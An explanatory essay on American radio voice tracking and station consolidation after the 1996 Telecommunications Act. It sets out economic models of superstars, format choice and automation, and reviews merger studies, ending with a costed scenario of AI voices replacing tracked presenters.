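# Radio consolidation, voice tracking and what they suggest about AI replacing media workers

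## How voice tracking works and how US radio ownership was concentrated

In voice tracking, a radio presenter records only the speech for a show, and software later places it between the songs so that the result sounds live. The presenter may be in the same building or two thousand miles away. American stations have done this in some form for decades, but it became a routine way to staff a music station in the late 1990s, after Congress lifted most of the limits on how many stations one company could own and a few companies bought hundreds each. People in radio have argued since about how many jobs were lost, whether towns lost a service, and whether listeners minded. Now that software can write and speak as well as play recordings, writers, translators, voice actors and journalists also want to know what happened to an earlier group of media workers whose output a company could cheaply reuse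 somewhere else.

### A voice-tracked hour

A music programmer, usually working with scheduling software, first draws up a log of every song, commercial, jingle and announcement in the order they will air. The log follows the station's clock, a template that sets what happens at each point in the hour. For example, the presenter might name the last three songs before the commercials at 22 minutes past and give the weather at 44 minutes past, with room left near the top of the hour for the legally required station identification.

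The presenter then records the talk and skips the music. The software plays the end of one song and the beginning of the next while the presenter speaks across the join. It saves the speech as a file tied to that point in the log, then jumps to the next join. Because talk fills only a small part of a music hour, a presenter for Clear Channel, then the largest American radio company, could finish a five-hour shift in about an hour in 2002. That figure comes from a Wall Street Journal article by Anna Wilde Mathews, which senators placed in the record of a January 2003 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, published as *Media Ownership* (2007).

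Many pop songs open with a few seconds of instrumental, and presenters try to talk right through it and stop just as the singing starts, which they call hitting the post. This takes some skill, and a live presenter gets only one attempt. Someone recording alone can try again or use software to adjust the speed of the voice until it fits, so a tracked show can sound tidier than a live one.

An out-of-town presenter has to get local detail from the station. Mathews followed Geoff Alan, a San Diego presenter who hosted 10 a.m. to 3 p.m. every weekday on KISS FM in Boise, Idaho, a city he had never visited. Boise's programme director, Hoss Grigg, wrote a guide for his out-of-town presenters covering how locals pronounce the city's name ("BOY-see"), the main roads, sports teams, high schools and some nightspots. He also ran a website listing upcoming concerts and station events, and he phoned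 the presenters. After one call about a station party the night before, Alan told Boise listeners how wild it had been. He greeted people using names from Boise e-mails or San Diego callers, and sometimes names he had invented. In a show he recorded three days ahead, he described spending Saturday night at a Boise club with the station's street promoter, whom he had never met and who actually went on Friday.

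At Capstar, a chain that later became part of Clear Channel, local staff wrote the scripts for links, weather and traffic and sent them over the company network to Austin, Texas. Ten announcers in Austin recorded the speech for evening and overnight shows on 37 stations, according to a 1998 USA Today report quoted in *Radio Deregulation and Consolidation*, a background paper from Vanderbilt University's Curb Center.

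The show can air without anyone operating it. A computer follows the log, plays each song, voice file and commercial from its hard disk, and overlaps them so that the transitions sound natural. If playback stalls, a manager can often fix it from home. Telephone calls are harder to automate. The Boise station first tried a separate voice-mail box for each absent presenter, but Grigg gave up on that and set the studio line to ring busy unless an employee was in the room.

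Other kinds of radio can sound much like voice tracking but work differently. Syndication sends one finished programme to many stations, whereas Alan recorded separate links for Boise, Medford in Oregon, and Santa Barbara. Plain automation has no host at all, only songs, jingles and commercials in sequence. In what engineers call live assist, a computer plays the music while a presenter in the studio talks in real time, and can therefore take a call or mention a storm. A station may have a presenter there while another with identical equipment has none. Voice tracking can also be done locally. Plenty of presenters record their own Saturday show on a Thursday, or do middays live on a country station and track the overnight shift on the rock station next door under another name.

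It is unclear how much of American radio worked this way in the early 2000s. The Curb Center cites a Fortune magazine estimate of about 15 per cent of programming. The same figure came up at the Senate hearing as Clear Channel's own share. Robert Short, a former station owner from Syracuse, New York, found that hard to believe because he kept hearing the same voice on the company's stations in several states, though he had no count of his own.

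### Automation before consolidation

Radio automation equipment is much older than the big chains. In 1956 the engineer Paul Schafer installed his first automation system at KGEE in Bakersfield, California, whose owner wanted to broadcast all night without anyone in the building. Jukebox record changers played the music, tape decks played the commercials, and the system moved to the next item whenever it detected silence, so a pause in a song could start the next item too early. Schafer replaced the silence trigger with a 25 Hz tone, inaudible to listeners, near the end of each tape item, which also allowed items to overlap. In 1959 he bought a station in Reno, Nevada, to demonstrate automation, and ran it with a staff of three. His company sold more than 1,000 systems.

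By the 1970s, voice tracking was common on FM stations. Presenters recorded their links on reels or endless-loop cartridges, and racks of machines played them in turn. Some stations even automated the time check, with one cartridge player holding the announcements for even minutes and another those for odd minutes, so the right one was always ready. But somebody still had to change reels and reload cartridges, and sending a show to another city meant sending a tape.

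Computers with large hard disks eliminated most of that handling. Prophet Systems Innovations' *Company Profile* (2001) dates the Windows version of its automation software to 1993. Capstar bought the firm in 1998, and it later became a division of Clear Channel. Mathews reported that in the late 1990s Clear Channel and the companies it absorbed installed digital systems in all their stations and linked them in one high-speed network, so a recording could move between cities as easily as between studios.

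Randy Michaels, who ran Clear Channel's radio division, compared the complaints he heard with those of an earlier generation, when stations replaced live orchestras with records. The comparison is fair with regard to technology, since a station owner could have automated the overnight shift forty years before the 1996 law. But it was new for a single company to share presenters among a thousand networked stations, and that required a change in the ownership rules.

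### Licences, the public interest and localism

Every broadcast station in the United States needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Two stations on the same frequency in the same area would interfere with each other, so the government gives one licensee exclusive use of the frequency, free of charge. In return, the licensee must serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", a standard dating from the Radio Act of 1927. Each licence covers a single station in a named community and runs for up to eight years, as the FCC's *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019) explains. Before renewing a licence, the FCC must find that the station has served the public interest, has not seriously violated the law or the FCC's rules, and has shown no pattern of lesser violations.

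Renewing a radio licence was once riskier, at least on paper, because a rival could apply for the same licence when it expired and argue that it would do a better job. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 ended those contests by forbidding the FCC to consider another applicant until it had rejected the incumbent. Sterling (2006), in *Transformation*, a legal history of the Act's effects on radio, found no station that had lost its licence under the new renewal test in its first decade. This matters for voice tracking because a broadcaster that cut local staff no longer had to fear that a local competitor would cite the cuts at renewal time.

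Localism is the policy aim that a station should serve the needs of the community it is licensed to. In a May 2026 public notice, the FCC (2026) traced it to the public interest standard and to a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that calls for a fair distribution of radio service among states and communities. Stations must air material that responds to local needs and file a quarterly list of the local issues they covered. They choose the material themselves because the First Amendment and the Communications Act bar the FCC from censoring them. The duty does not require presenters to live in the community or speak live. A separate rule came closer to requiring a local presence by making stations keep their main studio in or near their community, but the FCC repealed it in 2017.

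People who argue over whether a station is local often mean different things: where the owner lives, where the studio is, whose voice is on the air, or what the voice talks about. When stations promote themselves as "live and local", they mean that the presenter is in the area and speaking in real time. Lowry Mays, Clear Channel's chief executive, was talking about management when he told the 2003 hearing that the company made "absolutely no Syracuse decisions in San Antonio", its headquarters, and that a local programme director picked every record. In Boise, by contrast, a brand manager in San Diego chose the music and gave little weight to listeners' requests. Short described a service that depends on having somebody with authority nearby to ask. When he owned a station in Syracuse, people would hand him announcements in the grocery store and he would get them on the air.

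### The limits before and after 1996

For most of the twentieth century, the FCC limited how many radio stations a company could own. From the 1950s to the early 1980s, the limit was seven AM and seven FM stations nationwide. The FCC then raised it in stages to 12 of each, then 18, and by 1994 to 20. Within one local market, a company could usually own only one AM and one FM station until 1992, when the FCC began to allow two of each in larger markets.

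The case for going further was partly financial. The number of commercial stations had grown by 21 per cent during the 1980s, and by the FCC's own reckoning more than half of all radio stations lost money in 1990, as the Curb Center recounts. The broadcasters' trade association lobbied for relief. The Telecommunications Act, which dealt mainly with telephones and cable television, passed the House of Representatives by 414 votes to 16 and the Senate by 91 to 5, and President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996. It abolished the national cap on radio altogether. Locally it replaced the old limits with a scale, which the FCC's *Multiple Ownership of Radio Stations* sets out:

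| Commercial stations in the market | Most that one owner may hold | Most in one service (AM or FM) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45 or more | 8 | 5 |
| 30 to 44 | 7 | 4 |
| 15 to 29 | 6 | 4 |
| 14 or fewer | 5, and no more than half of the stations | 3 |

The limits in the right-hand column are called subcaps. The scale is still in force, but the FCC plans to vote in December 2026 on easing the local caps and dropping the subcaps. McLane (2026), in *FCC Will Vote on Ownership Rules in December*, calls the proposal almost certain to pass.

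The scale was looser than it looks because it counts stations, not listeners, so five weak AM stations count as much as the five most popular FM stations in town. The limits also depended on how the FCC defined a market. Until 2003 it used maps of overlapping signals, and Sterling reports that Clear Channel held 11 to 15 stations in each of 16 markets under that method. The FCC then adopted the market boundaries of Arbitron, the radio ratings company. This made the limits stricter, but owners could keep the stations they already had until they sold them.

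### Clear Channel and the fall in the number of owners

Buying began at once, and more than 4,400 stations changed hands in 1996 and 1997. Clear Channel went from about 60 stations in 1996 to over 1,200 by January 2003, according to Senator John McCain's statement at the hearing. Other counts differ by dozens of stations, depending on the date. The company grew largely by buying other chains, and ended up with just under a tenth of all American stations but a much larger share of industry revenue. Sterling puts that share at nearly 27 per cent in March 2002, while Mays told the senators it was about 20 per cent.

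The number of US radio station owners fell by 39 per cent, from 5,133 in 1996 to 3,121 in 2007, according to RBR's *FCC*, a trade-press report on a 2007 review by FCC economist George Williams. Most of the decline came early in that period. Radio World's *Radio Since 1996*, which covers the same review, reports that an average of 18.5 per cent of stations changed hands each year from 1996 to 2000, compared with 7.8 per cent a year from 2001 to 2006.

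The number of radio owners also fell steeply within individual cities, where the figures better reflect listeners' choices than national totals do because people mostly listen to local stations. In the five years or so after the Act, New York went from 33 owners to 22, Chicago from 59 to 37 and Washington from 31 to 21, according to FCC figures cited by Sterling. The number of stations meanwhile rose by about 5 per cent, so consolidation, the passing of many stations into fewer hands, did not reduce the number of signals on the dial. In a typical city, several stations now belonged to one cluster, a group of stations under one owner that often shared a building.

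Two private equity firms, Bain Capital and Thomas H. Lee Partners, bought Clear Channel in 2008, largely with borrowed money that Clear Channel then had to repay. The company renamed itself iHeartMedia in 2014, filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2018 owing about $20 billion, and came out of bankruptcy in 2019 with roughly $10 billion less debt. Cumulus, which had become the second-largest owner by number of stations, filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and Audacy, formerly Entercom, did so in 2024.

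### Why large owners gained most from voice tracking

According to Mathews, the Boise station typically paid $4,000 to $6,000 a year for a voice-tracked weekday presenter. A local one might have cost five times as much in salary and benefits, so voice tracking saved roughly $16,000 to $24,000 a year per shift. The pay could be that low because Alan already had a job in San Diego and needed only about another hour to make a Boise show.

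An independent station could also have hired a distant freelancer, but a chain already employed the presenters, ran its stations on one network, and could coordinate their programming so that the same work served more than one station. Clear Channel gave 47 stations the KISS name, with shared logos, promotions and contests. The Boise and Medford stations even had identical playlists, because the company judged their audiences to be alike. When Boise's classic rock station became KISS in March 2000, the change took about two weeks. Every weekday presenter was then in another city, from the breakfast host in Los Angeles to the evening host in Tampa, and two of the old station's presenters lost their jobs.

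Ratings in Boise rose as costs fell, and Grigg took this as a sign that a station could do better without live presenters. This is weak evidence, because the station had switched its format from rock to pop at the same time, and that change could account for the whole rise in ratings.

Nearly everything written about radio in this period has the same problem. Ownership, technology and the industry's revenue all changed within a few years of one another, and any of them could have reduced a station's staff.

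Concentrated ownership can cut jobs even without voice tracking. When one company runs five stations from one building, it needs only one set of engineers, receptionists and salespeople. A Washington Post report on Clear Channel's Pittsburgh cluster found that five stations could run almost as cheaply as one. The debt that buyers took on to purchase stations can also lead to job cuts, because the interest is due whether or not advertising is selling.

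Small owners can automate too, as those who bought Schafer's machines did. Large owners with good equipment do not have to use it to replace live presenters. Citadel, a chain of 205 stations, owned KISS's main pop rival in Boise and kept live presenters on the air there all day on weekdays, except from midnight to 5:30 a.m.

Falling revenue across the industry, the explanation station owners tend to give, cannot account for the first wave of voice tracking. Stations were in real trouble around 1990, but by the Curb Center's figures, radio's advertising revenue rose from $12.3 billion in 1996 to $19.6 billion in 2003, while Clear Channel built its network and filled it with tracked shows. Falling revenue explains more of what came later. Revenue dropped sharply in the recession of 2008 and 2009 and never regained its earlier level, as advertisers moved to the internet. By then the chains,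 their debts and their networks were already in place, which makes the later cuts much harder to assign to any one cause.

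## What economic theory predicts when one presenter can serve many stations

Economic models can at least show what a change in ownership, technology or revenue would do by itself, even when all three change together. Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars (1981) deals with cheap copying, Peter Steiner's model of radio programming (1952) with who owns the stations, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model with machines doing work that people used to do. None of these economists was writing about voice tracking. Their models all take demand for the product as given, so they are little help with radio's falling advertising revenue.

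### Superstars

Rosen's "The Economics of Superstars" tries to explain why a few performers earn so much more than others who are nearly as good. It makes two main assumptions. The first is that quantity doesn't make up for lower quality, since hearing several mediocre singers is not as good as hearing one great one. The second is that a performer puts in about the same effort however many people are listening, so a broadcast or recording can reach another thousand people at little extra cost.

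Suppose ten towns each have one station and one presenter. An ordinary presenter brings in $50,000 of advertising a year, and the best brings in $52,000. If everyone has to work live, the best presenter is worth only $2,000 more than any other. If all ten stations can use the best presenter's recordings, that advantage is worth $20,000, and the other nine presenters lose their shifts although each brings in only about 4 per cent less. The premium for being best is the difference in revenue per station multiplied by the number of stations the presenter can serve. Cheaper copying therefore raises pay at the top even if nobody's work improves.

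Rosen also saw a limit to this. If quality drops as the audience grows, as it does when a concert moves from a hall of moderate size to Yankee Stadium, other performers still have a market. In radio, quality drops because the presenter knows less about each place. A presenter who records for three cities can more or less keep up with the roads and high schools in each, but nobody could do that for forty. Tracked shows are also not pure copies, since Geoff Alan had to record a separate one for Boise.

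Alan's pay also fits the theory poorly. In Rosen's theory, stars get rich because buyers bid against each other for them. Boise's voice-tracked presenters cost about a fifth as much as local ones, and Alan already worked for the station's owner. If many other presenters could have done the show about equally well, Alan had little bargaining power, and most of the saving went to the company.

A fall in the number of presenters would fit Rosen's superstar theory, but it would also fit plain cost-cutting by a few large employers. Pay should show which explanation is right, because Rosen's theory requires the gap between the top and the middle to widen. If chains gave recorded shifts to whoever was cheapest, or if pay at the top fell along with everyone else's, the theory would be wrong about radio even if many presenters lost their jobs. Economists later tested the theory on entertainers' pay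 as television stations opened across the United States.

### Three stations and a hundred listeners

Steiner modelled which programmes stations would choose to broadcast, and whether competition would give listeners more variety than a monopoly. Brenner's *Government Regulation of Radio Program Format Changes* lists eleven assumptions behind the model, whose predictions depend mostly on a few of them. Every station wants the largest audience it can get. Each type of programme has a fixed number of fans, who turn the radio off if no station offers it. Stations with the same type of programme split its fans equally, and a programme costs the same to make however many people hear it.

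Suppose that of 100 listeners, 60 want pop, 25 want country and 15 want news. Stations with the same format split its fans equally, and each new station picks the format that would bring it the most listeners. The first station plays pop and gets all 60. The second also plays pop, because half the pop audience is 30 people and country would bring only 25. The third would get only 20 listeners from pop, so it plays country. The 15 news fans turn their radios off, the other 85 people listen, and no station can gain listeners by switching formats.

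If one company owned all three stations, a second pop station would only take listeners from its first. The company would do better to run one station of each format and reach all 100 people.

Competing owners eventually serve smaller audiences if there are enough stations. Brenner uses the example of a county with 1,140 listeners, of whom 600 want Top 40, 250 classical music, 175 news and 115 religious programmes. A single owner needs four stations to satisfy everybody, while competing owners do not offer news until the fifth or sixth station opens, or religious programmes until the ninth.

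The 1996 Act did not let anyone own every station in a large city, so a merger between two of several rivals is more realistic. Spitzer works through an example in *Television Duopoly in Small Markets and Diversity of the Airwaves* with three television stations and 1,000 viewers, of whom 700 want moderate news, 150 want liberal news and 150 want conservative news. Viewers spend nine of their ten monthly viewing hours on their preferred slant and one sampling the others, but they do not watch if no station offers the slant they prefer. Three competing stations all choose moderate news, and each gets 2,333 viewer-hours a month. A station that switched to conservative news would get only 2,050.

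If two of the stations merge and one switches to conservative programming, some of the moderate viewers it loses go to its new partner, so the company keeps them. On Spitzer's assumptions, the pair would get about 4,667 viewer-hours with two moderate stations and 5,275 with one moderate and one conservative. The merger therefore adds a choice for viewers, even though a competitor remains. Spitzer's article grew out of consulting for the National Association of Broadcasters, the trade group that had lobbied for looser ownership limits, though the association neither paid for the article nor controlled its content.

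In 1974 a federal appeals court told the FCC to consider whether the public would lose out if WEFM, a classical station in Chicago, switched to rock. Brenner points out that the court's reasoning was close to Steiner's, except that the court wanted a regulator rather than a monopolist to coordinate formats. The FCC preferred to leave formats to the market. Brenner doubted the court's economics, partly because Chicago had 61 stations, enough that competition would probably give a sizeable minority its format anyway. The case for a single owner is stronger in places with only a few stations.

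### When listeners accept a second choice

Steiner's result assumes that people prefer silence to their second choice. Beebe's *Institutional Structure and Program Choices in Television Markets* (1977) gave counterexamples. If the country and news fans would all put up with pop, an owner of three stations could reach everybody with one pop station and would have no reason to pay for anything else. In Spitzer's version, a merged company may leave one of its two stations off the air if enough viewers accept second choices.

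Anderson and Gabszewicz (2005) write in *The media and advertising* that competing broadcasters would offer different programmes in this situation to win listeners from each other. Whether they would depends on how many stations compete and how many listeners each format attracts. If all 100 listeners accept pop, a third station gets 33 of them by playing pop and only 25 by playing country, so all three play pop. Country becomes worthwhile once there are four or five stations.

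Most real audiences are probably somewhere in between. The middle row of this table shows the case where half of the country fans and half of the news fans would accept pop.

| What country and news fans will accept | Three rival stations | One owner of three stations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only their first choice | Pop, pop, country: 85 listen | Pop, country, news: 100 listen |
| Half of them would accept pop | Pop, pop, pop: 80 listen | Pop, plus any other format that pays for itself: 80 to 100 listen |
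| All of them would accept pop | Pop, pop, pop: 100 listen | Pop only: 100 listen |

In the middle row, voice tracking could also affect variety. With pop alone, the owner reaches 80 per cent of listeners. Country would add 12.5 points and news 7.5. Suppose a live country station costs as much to run as advertisers would pay for 15 points of audience. The owner would not open one. If recorded presenters cut that cost to the equivalent of 5 points, a country station would make money. A news station would probably still lose money, because recording the announcer does not reduce the cost of reporting. Voice tracking could therefore increase the number of music formats without adding news.

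More formats do not necessarily make listeners better off. Brenner imagines 100,000 drivers who would each pay 75 cents a year for soft background music and 50,000 others who would each pay $2 for progressive rock. The smaller group values its station more, at $100,000 against $75,000, but a broadcaster seeking the largest audience will play the background music. Anderson and Gabszewicz explain that advertisers pay more to reach people who are likely to buy their products, so programming leans towards those people's tastes.

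Wildman and Owen, in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, doubt another of Steiner's assumptions, that programmes of the same type are perfect substitutes. If they are, a second pop station is a waste. But two pop stations may compete by hiring better presenters or knowing more about the town, and a merger that replaces one of them with a country station also ends that competition.

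Steiner's model doesn't account for listeners' dislike of commercials. Anderson and Gabszewicz consider this a serious gap, since a station that runs too many will lose listeners who switch to a rival or turn the radio off. A company that owned every station in town would lose only those who turned it off.

The model also covers just one city. Clear Channel's Boise and Medford stations had identical playlists, yet each would count as a pop station in its own market. A chain could give every city more formats while making the cities more alike, and the model would measure only the increase in formats.

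The prediction Steiner's model makes about mergers is fairly easy to test, and economists have tested it on American radio since 1996. If cities where mergers had concentrated ownership lost formats, or gained fewer than comparable cities, that would count against the model. A rise in all cities would not support it, because cheaper automation could increase the number of formats without any mergers.

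### Displacement, savings and new tasks

In Steiner's model, stations choose formats at a given cost, and the results are the same whether that cost is a presenter's salary or a computer. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) instead treats production as a set of tasks, some of which people do and some of which machines do. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work (the displacement effect). Automation also saves money, and if lower costs lead to more output, employers need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New tasks can also appear in which people have an advantage over machines, such as maintaining the network that carries the recordings.

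The productivity effect looks weak in radio. Listeners already pay nothing, so a station cannot attract more by cutting its price, and a company cannot open another station without a licence. The company could lower its advertising rates or add a format, but it could just as well use the savings to pay interest on its debts.

A hypothetical chain has 40 stations, each with five shifts a day. It pays $25,000 a year for a live presenter and $5,000 for a recorded weekday shift, which roughly follows the Boise figures. If every shift is live, the chain needs 200 presenters. If only the mornings are live and each morning host records four more shifts, it needs 40.

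| | All shifts live | Mornings live, hosts record the rest | Mornings live, software voices the rest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Presenters | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Shifts recorded by a person | 0 | 160 | 0 |
| Total paid to presenters per year | $5 million | $1.8 million | $1 million |
| Pay per remaining presenter | $25,000 | $45,000 | $25,000 |

Recording eliminates 160 jobs. The 40 remaining presenters each earn 80 per cent more, but presenters' total earnings fall by 64 per cent. They each work about nine hours a day, with five hours live and four recordings of about an hour each. The example leaves out the work presenters do besides talking on air, such as answering the phone and attending station events, which other station staff would have to take on or which would go undone.

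Forty separately owned stations could make the same cut without a network. Each morning host would record the rest of the day for their own station, and listeners would hear one person all day and into the night. In a chain, hosts can record for each other's stations, so each town gets five different voices, although four of them are from somewhere else. The number of jobs is the same in both cases, but common ownership makes the cut more tolerable to listeners by giving them more variety.

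Replacing live shifts with recordings eliminates the same number of jobs whether it saves a lot of money or a little. If a live shift costs *w* a year and a recorded one costs *r*, replacing *n* shifts saves *n*(*w* − *r*), but presenters lose all *n* shifts whenever *r* is even slightly lower than *w*. At the Boise prices, 160 recorded shifts save $3.2 million, which could pay for 128 new jobs at $25,000 if the company chose to spend it that way. If each recorded shift cost $24,000, just as many presenters would be out of work, but the saving would be only $160,000, enough for six jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation with such small savings "so-so" technology because it is good enough to replace people but saves too little to create much work elsewhere.

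"Automation and New Tasks" attributes the slower growth of US employment over three decades to faster displacement of workers, especially in manufacturing, together with fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. This makes its model plausible but is not evidence about radio.

The task model is harder to refute than the others, because a suitable mixture of its three effects can fit almost any change in total employment. The individual effects give firmer predictions. After a station automates, presenters should work fewer hours for each hour of broadcasting, and unless new tasks appear, wages should take a smaller share of the station's income. If stations that adopted voice tracking showed neither change relative to similar stations that did not, that would count against the model. However, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo note that simple before-and-after or cross-industry evidence misses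 market-wide effects. Presenters who lose their jobs, for example, may compete for the remaining live ones and push down pay there too, which would make the stations that automated look less different from the rest.

### Replacing the recordings with AI

In the last column of the table, software writes local text for each of the 160 recorded shifts and reads it in a synthetic voice. No additional presenters lose their jobs, but each of the 40 hosts loses the $20,000 a year they earned from recordings. If the chain had instead employed 20 people only to record shifts, each recording eight a day, all 20 would lose their jobs.

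Suppose the software costs $1,000 per shift per year, and each shift contains 15 minutes of speech that somebody listens to before it airs. Across the chain, this takes 40 hours of listening a day, or five full-time jobs. After paying for the software and five checkers at $25,000 each, the chain saves about $515,000 a year compared with voice tracking. This is about a sixth of what it saved by moving from live presenters to recordings, which had already removed most of the payroll.

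Any count of the jobs lost to AI therefore depends heavily on how much programming was still live beforehand. The same software would replace 160 presenters at a chain that still broadcast entirely live and none at a chain that already recorded everything outside the mornings.

Tracked and synthetic presenters also differ in which costs grow as a company adds towns:

| Cost | Live presenter | Tracked presenter | AI presenter |
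| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talk for a five-hour shift | Five hours of work | About one hour of work | Computer time |
| A version for another town | Another presenter | About another hour, plus local notes | Little more computer time |
| Finding out what is happening locally | Partly free, because the presenter lives there | Somebody at the station has to pass it on | Somebody or some data feed has to supply it |
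| Catching mistakes | The presenter can notice them | The presenter can notice them, but may not know the town | A paid checker, or nobody |
| Responding to late news | The presenter can do it at once | Somebody has to record again or go on air | Quick, if the news reaches the software |

With voice tracking, each additional town takes up more of somebody's time, as Boise did for Hoss Grigg and his out-of-town presenters, so a company in a hurry has a reason to keep the talk general enough to run anywhere. Software mostly removes that reason. Once it has the concert listings and weather for 40 towns, making 40 versions of a show costs little more than making one. Towns that used to get generic talk could then hear about their own roads and high schools.

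But the software only reduces the cost of writing and reading the words. Somebody still has to find out that the school board has changed its plans or that a road has flooded, and that costs about as much as before. If a company also cuts the people who gathered this news, the software will have less to work with. It may repeat what is already online, or produce something that sounds local but is wrong, as Alan did without AI when he invented a Saturday night in Boise.

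When tailoring a show to each town costs little, owners are also more tempted to replace the shifts that are still live. In the 40-station chain, using AI for the 160 recorded shifts could well increase local content, because those shifts had little of it. But using it for the 40 morning shows would remove the people most likely to know what had happened in town overnight. A good way to distinguish these outcomes would be to measure how much of the local information was accurate, recent and not already available from another outlet. Counting how often a station mentions its town would not distinguish them.

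## Studies of radio mergers: variety, advertising, costs and listening

Steiner's model predicts that a company with several stations in one city will spread them across formats. Economists got a good chance to test this after 1996, when ownership changed quickly and by different amounts in different cities. They also estimated what the mergers did to advertising prices, running costs and audiences. Their data cover owners, formats, songs and revenue, but almost never what presenters said or where they were speaking from.

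### Why the 1996 Act is a natural experiment

To measure what mergers do, researchers look for a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some places more than others for reasons unrelated to the outcome they are studying. Comparing cities that have few owners with cities that have many would not show the effect of mergers. Large cities have more owners and more formats because they have more people, and a company may buy into a city because radio there is already changing.

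The Telecommunications Act was such an event because its new ownership caps depended on market size. It let one company own two more stations than before in small markets and as many as four more in the largest. If mergers create variety, the number of formats should have grown fastest where the law allowed the most merging.

Berry and Waldfogel (2001), in *Do Mergers Increase Product Variety?*, made this comparison for 243 markets, using trade directories and ratings from 1993 and 1997. The average concentration index, which would be 10,000 in a market with a single owner, rose from 1,272 to 2,096. The average market changed as follows:

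| Stations received in 1993 | Markets | Change in owners | Change in stations | Change in formats | Change in formats per station |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 15 | 55 | −0.33 | +3.94 | +2.73 | +0.004 |
| 15 to 29 | 149 | −3.56 | +3.44 | +3.39 | +0.065 |
| 30 or more | 39 | −8.95 | +1.15 | +4.18 | +0.104 |

The largest markets lost 30 per cent of their owners and gained hardly any stations, yet they added the most formats. Berry and Waldfogel estimated that for every ten owners a market lost, it had about three fewer stations and one and a half more formats than it would have had otherwise.

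The result for formats is the weaker of the two. Using population instead of the legal size bands to predict how much a market would consolidate cut the estimated gain in formats by almost half and left it statistically insignificant. In the 158 markets with data from 1989, the gain disappeared after subtracting the trend from before the Act. The rise in formats per station held up in every version, but part of it is arithmetic. A new station often duplicates an existing format, so a market where fewer stations open will have more formats per station even if no owner changes programming. The safest reading is that mergers kept some new stations off the air without reducing the number of formats.

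It is hard to say whether listeners lost anything when fewer stations opened. Berry and Waldfogel had earlier estimated that large markets had three times as many stations in 1993 as would have been best for advertisers and station owners combined, but their estimate did not include the value of the extra stations to listeners.

The comparison between large and small markets also measures only the effect of changing the local caps. Congress abolished the national cap everywhere on the same day, so even a large effect from that change might not appear as a difference between cities. This is a serious gap for studying voice tracking, because sharing presenters between cities depended on national chains. If the chains saved most by using big-city presenters on small-city stations, voice tracking may have changed radio most in small markets, where changing the local caps had the least effect.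 The data also end in spring 1997, before the chains had finished linking their stations.

### What a format count measures

Other studies are less encouraging. An FCC staff review by George Williams and Scott Roberts, summarised by the Center for Effective Government, found that the average number of owners per market fell from 13.5 in 1996 to 9.9 in 2002, while the average number of formats barely changed, from 10.1 to 10.2. *The Effects of Mergers on Product Positioning* (Sweeting, 2010) notes that a 2001 FCC study found smaller increases in the number of formats in large markets, the opposite of Berry and Waldfogel's pattern.

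The studies cover different years and classify stations differently. The directory that Berry and Waldfogel used had 46 formats in 1997, some of them hybrids. Between 1993 and 1997, the share of stations it listed as a mixture of adult contemporary and top 40 rose from 0.18 to 2.01 per cent, while plain adult contemporary fell from 8.51 to 6.61 per cent. Some of these stations had presumably changed their music, but others may only have received a more precise label. A city with eight adult contemporary stations is more likely to have one relabelled than a town with only one, so finer labels could add more formats in large cities even if no station changed its music.

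Some new formats also add much more variety than others. Berry and Waldfogel compared the 30 most-played songs in each format during a week in 1998. Fourteen of the rock songs were also on the alternative list, but none of the country songs were on any other list. A company that switches its second rock station to alternative adds one format to the city's total, just as it would by switching to country.

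Merged companies may have a reason to prefer the smaller change, because placing their stations closer together in format can keep a rival out. Berry and Waldfogel imagine formats as points on a line from 0 to 1, with listeners spread evenly along it. People listen less the further a station is from their own taste. In one example, a company with two stations and no threat of competition would do best to put them at 0.25 and 0.75. But a rival could then open at 0.5 and attract 18.75 per cent of all possible listening, more than the 17 per cent it needs to cover its costs. If the company instead commits to 0.29 and 0.71, the rival would attract only about 16.6 per cent and would stay out.

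Actual station pairs partly fit this pattern. Of pairs with the same owner in the same city, 27.7 per cent had different formats that shared at least one top-30 song, compared with 22.0 per cent of pairs with the same owner in different cities and 17.6 per cent of all pairs. The overlap was also greater in larger markets, where a smaller gap between stations could support a newcomer. Owners may have chosen similar formats to deter rivals, but a sales team might also find it easier to sell advertising on two stations with similar audiences.

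### Songs within a city and between cities

Comparing the songs that stations played avoids most of the problems with format labels. *Radio Market Structure and Music Diversity* (Williams, Brown and Alexander, 2002), an FCC staff paper, compared stations' ten most-played songs in March 1996 and March 2001. For each pair of stations, it counted the songs in one top ten that were missing from the other, so 10 meant no songs in common. The average for stations with the same format, mostly in different cities, fell from 6.51 to 6.35. Nine of the twelve formats became more uniform, while country and two urban formats became less so.

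Williams and colleagues then followed 174 stations that appeared in both years. Stations with the same format generally became more alike, but those competing in the same city moved apart, though the second result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. They found no clear effect when two stations came under common ownership. Their variables together explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much pairs of stations changed. The sample came mainly from the largest markets.

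Sweeting had much better data: electronic logs of the songs that 1,094 music stations played in the first week of each month from April 1998 to December 2001. The average station played 1,367 songs by 177 artists in a five-day week. Sweeting treated each artist's share of a station's songs as a coordinate and defined the distance between two stations as the angle between them, scaled from 0 (identical proportions) to 1 (no artists in common). For example, if one station gives two thirds of its songs to artist A and a third to artist B, and another divides its songs equally among A, B and C, the distance between them is about 0.44.

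The sample had 688 pairs of stations that shared a city and a format. On average, 55 per cent of a station's songs were by artists the other never played when the pair had different owners, and 66 per cent when they had the same owner. Ownership changed from separate to common, or the reverse, 46 times. After a merger, the two stations' playlists became less alike, as Steiner's model would suggest, but more like those of competing stations. The two stations' combined audience grew at the expense of rivals in the same format, but the format's total audience and overall variety of music did not grow.

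Sweeting had nothing like the legal size bands to show that the mergers caused these changes. The argument rests instead on timing and on similar results across different kinds of deal. This is fairly persuasive for playlists, which stations review every few weeks, though 46 changes of ownership is not a large number.

The logs list songs and commercial breaks but not what presenters said. Sweeting therefore assumed that concentrated ownership had no important effect on the quality of the talk, including how funny the presenters were. This is a sensible simplification in a study of music, but it means the study can't test the main complaint about voice tracking, which is about the quality of the talk.

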